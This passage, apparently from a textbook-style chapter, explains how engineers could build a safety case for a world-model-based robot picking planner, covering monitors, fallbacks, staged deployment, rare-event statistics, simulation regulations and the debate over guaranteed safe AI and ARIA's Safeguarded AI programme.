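- Asking a person helps with unusual cases, if someone is available. In the 5% example above, the monitor raises 135 alarms in 1,000 picks. At 30 seconds each, they would take up more than an hour of the shift.

When the model is uncertain about a single grasp, replanning may be enough, but a drift alarm means the model itself may be unreliable. Engineers should then turn the planner off until they find the cause.

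### When a fallback protects

A fallback protects the arm and the objects only if the alarm comes in time, the fallback can still reach a safe state, and it doesn't depend on whatever has failed.

The time between the alarm and the expected harm has to cover the computation, any human reaction and the stop. ContactGuard starts its check half a second before the gripper closes and needs 22 milliseconds, which leaves about 0.48 seconds. An arm moving at 0.2 metres per second and decelerating at 1 metre per second squared would stop in 0.2 seconds, after travelling 20 mm. That is soon enough if the fingers have at least 20 mm of room. A person watching a screen would probably react too slowly to stop the arm in time.

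An early alarm helps only if a safe action is still available. In the most cautious of the fusion runs described earlier, none was, because the beam power was already at its permitted minimum. Similarly, once the arm is holding a slipping jar above a hard floor, opening the gripper, closing it harder and standing still could all damage the jar. The engineers could require the planner to keep the jar low over the bin until the monitor confirms the grip.

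The old direct policy doesn't use the world model, so it can take over when the model's predictions are wrong. But both systems use the same camera. If someone knocks it, both may reach for the wrong place, and stopping is safer than switching. A limit on gripper force or arm speed would still apply if it works without the camera or any learned model.

The direct policy may also do worse as a fallback than its 70% success rate suggests, because it will get the picks that the monitor finds difficult. The chance that the protection works is

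$$P(\text{alarm in time}) \times P(\text{safe state reachable} \mid \text{alarm}) \times P(\text{fallback works} \mid \text{both})$$

If these are 87%, 95% and 70%, the system handles only about 58% of the failures it is meant to prevent. If the fallback succeeds in half of the flagged picks rather than 70%, the figure falls to 41%. Stopping is much more likely to prevent damage, but it doesn't deliver the object.

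The engineers can measure these probabilities by causing faults deliberately, using plastic jars instead of glass ones that might break. They could move the camera by a centimetre, dim the lights or add an object the model has never seen. For each fault, they would record when the alarm sounded, whether the arm could still reach a safe position and what the fallback did.

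## Making the case for deployment

The engineers now have replay scores, a comparison trial, a calibrated error bound, and measurements of the monitor and fallback. No single result shows that the planner is ready for the line. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from accurate predictions alone, because errors can also enter through observation, planning, execution or feedback, and can persist through updates.

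A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The stated use can start small, so that early mistakes do little harm.

### Four stages of use

1. **Logging.** The direct policy runs the arm. The planner makes its predictions and choices, and the software records them without acting on them. A model that passes the replay tests can start here.
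2. **Advice.** An operator sees the planner's proposed grasp and accepts or rejects it. This stage opens when the logged predictions stay within the error bound as often as promised and the planner meets its time limit.
3. **Restricted action.** The planner controls the arm for tins, in a few bins per shift. Before this, a supervised trial should show a gain of at least 5 points on tins, and the monitor and fallback should pass the fault tests.
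4. **Wider use.** The engineers add soft packages, then glass, then more shifts. Each addition needs a gain that has lasted through ordinary shifts and its own evidence on breakages.

Logging is safe and takes few resources, but like any open-loop test, it can't show what the planner's own choices would have led to. If the planner would have moved differently in 30% of picks, the logs don't contain the outcomes of those movements.

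Having the planner advise an operator gives the first real results for its choices. A shift of 1,000 picks leaves less than 30 seconds per pick, so the operator would review only a sample. If the operator filters out the worst proposals, the results will overstate the planner's performance, so the engineers should record the rejected proposals too. The operator may also approve everything out of habit, which the engineers can check by planting obviously bad proposals. If they plant 30 and the operator rejects them all, the engineers can be 95% confident that the operator would miss fewer than one in ten similar proposals.

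### What 3,000 harmless picks show

Suppose the planner completes 3,000 picks without breaking anything. If the true rate of harm is $p$ per pick and the picks are independent, the chance of $n$ harmless picks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 picks, the limit is 1 in 1,000. At 1,000 picks per shift, the planner could still break something every shift.

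| Harm rate to rule out | Harmless picks needed | Shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3,000 |

The limit is also an average over all objects. If a tenth of the picks involve glass jars, 3,000 picks include only 300 of them, and the limit for glass is 1 in 100. A single breakage in the 3,000 picks would raise the overall limit to about 1 in 630. Even a good planner can fail such a test by bad luck, since one that breaks an object every 10,000 picks on average has a 26% chance of at least one breakage in 3,000.

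Driving has the same problem on a much larger scale. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. American drivers were then involved in about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, ruling out a higher rate would take about 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take more than 10 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, no developer had then driven more than about 1.3 million miles.

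Fleets have since driven much further, but showing that their death rate is below the human rate still takes a great many miles. If nobody had died in the 127 million miles behind Waymo's safety claim, the upper limit on the death rate would still be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a claim about them needs far fewer miles.

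### Rules for stopping and for moving on

The engineers should write the stopping rules before the planner first controls the arm. Suppose they tolerate one breakage per 1,000 picks. Over 3,000 picks, a planner at that limit would break three objects on average. If they switch the planner off at the seventh breakage, they would have about a 3% chance of wrongly stopping a planner at the limit and about a 79% chance of stopping one that breaks three times as many objects.

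The engineers should expand the deployment only once they have shown that the breakage rate is below their limit. If they see no breakages in 3,000 picks, they have shown this and can move on. If they see between one and six, they have shown neither that the planner is safe enough nor that it is too dangerous, so it should stay at its current stage. They could collect more picks, but they should decide in advance how often to extend the test, as in the comparison trial.

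Other events call for different rules:

- If the arm touches a person, the whole arm stops at the first event.
- If the drift monitor raises an alarm, or the error bound grows beyond the planner's safety margin, the direct policy takes over until someone finds the cause. If the camera may be at fault, the arm stops instead.
- If the planner delivers fewer objects per hour than the direct policy for five shifts, the engineers remove it. It may be safe, but it isn't useful.

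The operator on shift should be able to switch the planner off without asking its developers. Someone outside the development team should approve the restart.

### What to repeat after a change

| Change | Repeat | May still be valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained world model | Replay tests, error calibration, monitor thresholds, logging, comparison trial, breakage count | Tests of a fallback that doesn't use the model |
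| New planner settings | Calibration on the planner's own picks, comparison trial, breakage count | Replay tests of the model |
| New direct policy | The same as for new planner settings, plus the fallback tests | Replay tests of the model |
| New product, camera or lamp | Replay tests, calibration and fault tests under the new conditions, breakage count for the affected picks | Results for picks the change doesn't affect |
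| New monitor or fallback | Fault tests, false-alarm rate, breakage count | Replay tests and error calibration |

If the engineers retrain the model every 30 shifts and restart the breakage count each time, no version's own record can support a limit below 1 in 10,000. They can keep using some of the old record by running the new version on logged picks. If it chooses the same movement as before in 98% of them, the old results still apply to those picks, and the engineers can concentrate new tests on the other 2%. The 2% still need testing, because if one in 100 of those changed movements broke something, they alone would add a breakage every 5,000 picks.

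Deployment can also change the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A million safe miles recorded before that change might no longer show that the cars are safe. Similarly, workers who see the arm cope with badly packed bins may start packing them worse.

### When simulated picks can count

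A world model could generate 300,000 imagined picks in far less time than 300 shifts. But to use them as evidence for a limit of 1 in 100,000, the engineers would have to show that the model misses real breakages less often than that. Checking this directly would take about 300,000 real picks, the same work the simulation was meant to save.

Simulation is more useful when engineers can split a rare event into more common parts. Suppose a jar breaks only if it first slips. Ordinary picks show, with 95% confidence, that jars slip in fewer than 1 in 500 picks. The engineers then make jars slip deliberately 300 times on the real arm, and none breaks, which shows with 95% confidence that the chance of a breakage after a slip is below 1 in 100. Multiplying the two limits gives fewer than 1 breakage in 50,000 picks. Either limit could be wrong, so the combined confidence is only 90%, but establishing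 the same limit at that confidence by testing whole picks would take about 115,000 picks without a breakage.

A world model could extend the 300 staged slips to heights and angles between those the engineers tried. The engineers would first have to check that it predicts the staged slips correctly, and those slips would have to resemble the ones on the line.

Multiplying failure rates is riskier when the result relies on two protections failing independently. If the planner and a backup each fail in 1 pick in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail together in 1 pick in 10,000. But if a knocked camera also disables both in 1 pick in 1,000, they will fail together in about 1 pick in 900.

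More imagined picks can't help with an event that is missing from the training data. Suppose no recording includes a cracked jar. Whether cracked jars survive a normal grip or shatter, the recordings could be exactly the same. Training on them would then produce the same model and the same prediction for a cracked jar, so nothing the model generates can show which outcome is real. An uncertainty estimate may show that cracked jars are outside the training data, but not whether they break. The engineers need evidence from elsewhere, such as a glass manufacturer's strength tests or their own tests of a few cracked jars with a force gauge.

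A simulated failure is still worth investigating, because the engineers can try to reproduce it on the real arm.

### What authorities require of simulation

The most recent rules are for driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the second, under which manufacturers must run a safety management system, test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor vehicles after deployment.

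The UN rules on automated driving set no single performance threshold, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley. A manufacturer therefore can't pass by reaching a fixed number of simulated miles. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* describes a requirement for "credible testing" with virtual toolchains, so the simulator itself needs supporting evidence. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

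The European Union already had similar requirements in Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. It permits virtual tests only if the simulation tools undergo a credibility assessment. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose.

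US defence rules distinguish between verification, validation and accreditation. Verification means checking whether a simulation's software matches its developer's specification. Validation means assessing how well the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. Accrediting a world model for each purpose separately would be useful for the bin, because a model good enough to rank grasps on tins may be useless for estimating how often glass breaks.

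The US National Academies' report on digital twins covers models that engineers keep updating with data from a particular physical system. It treats validating the model and measuring its uncertainty as ongoing work, since each update can change the model's errors.

None of these rules appears to include a test designed for learned simulators. The Academies' report discusses machine-learned models, but it recommends research and has no legal force. The general criteria still apply to a learned model, though some are harder to meet. In a hand-built simulator, an assessor can inspect the equation for friction and compare its constants with measurements. A video model has no such equation, so the assessor has to rely mostly on comparing its output with recordings, which are missing for the rarest events. Retraining also produces a new simulator, which may need a new assessment.

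### Proving safety relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests alone can't give strong enough assurance for highly capable AI systems, because testers can miss serious failures and conditions change. Their alternative has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, including what its designers don't know;
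- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the bin, the specification might limit the force on a glass jar and forbid the arm from lifting a jar high before the monitor has confirmed the grip. The world model would give every possible outcome of a planned movement over a range of jar weights and friction levels. The verifier would approve the movement only if none of those outcomes broke the specification. The conformal certificate for a simulated cart, described earlier, is a related but more limited method.

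A learned video model would make a weak foundation for a deployment case. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide if the approach succeeded, and they put a trained black-box simulator at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model's account of causes and effects. At level 4, a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to narrow this gap by having agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic version that software can verify, and measure the error between the two. The paper presents this as a vision and points to early results for some of the parts.

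The guarantee can allow for errors in the model, which add up over the steps of a pick, as in the earlier bound on the success rate. To limit the chance of harm to 1 in 100,000 over a 50-step pick, the engineers would need an error rate of at most about 1 in 5 million per step. To establish that from recordings alone, they would need about 15 million independent steps without an error.

### The argument over the world model

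Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this approach only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He also argues that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for existing verification tools.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the first objection with the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%. Dickson adds that autonomous cars, despite heavy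 investment, have no formal guarantee against crashing.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, has a good answer to the objection about network size. The network would submit a plan with a proof, and a much simpler program, the gatekeeper, would check the proof before letting the plan affect the world. The verifier would therefore not have to analyse the network.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, answers the objection about the world model in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model that only puts an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be right without predicting the exact temperature. She also proposes verifying plans over short periods, comparing the model with new observations, and switching to a backup controller when the two disagree. Every approach to safety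 relies on assumptions about the world, she adds, and this one makes them explicit. She accepts that the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains better than chatbots.

In a reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be narrow enough to be useful, and says a monitor would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The second point is weak, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check whether they still hold. The first is harder to answer. In the bin example, a model that allows every jar to slip at any moment is almost certainly sound, but few useful movements would pass the verifier. If the engineers narrow the model by assuming a minimum amount of friction, they need evidence that no wet or oily jar will fall below it, and the rare-event arithmetic applies to that evidence too.

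Whether the approach works therefore depends on the claim. A sound and useful model seems achievable for the speed of an empty gripper, where the physics is simple and a wide safety margin has little downside. It seems much less likely for predicting whether a camera-guided grasp will hold. In driving, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* discusses formal rules meant to ensure that a car following them doesn't cause accidents, although others still could. One participant in that discussion suggests "provable safety modulo assumptions" as a more accurate name.

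### What has become of the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could control systems in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, but it has since changed direction.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems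 and made cybersecurity the main focus. Existing projects in the first phase of the applications work were to run to their scheduled end.

Ammann now directs the programme. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA still hopes to move on to physical systems, including designs with a joint certificate for a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. For now, it is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will then attack that software.

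Software is a sensible place to start because models can match it more closely than they match physical systems. Ammann cites an earlier US defence programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But success in cybersecurity would not show that anyone can write a sound model of a physical interaction, such as a gripper handling a wet jar.

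The bin-picking engineers could use the same methods on a small part of their system, the program that limits the gripper's force and switches to the fallback. This program is short, and its rules are easy to state. A proof could show that it always sends the stop command after an alarm. The engineers would still need to test on the real arm whether the alarm comes in time and whether the brakes work.
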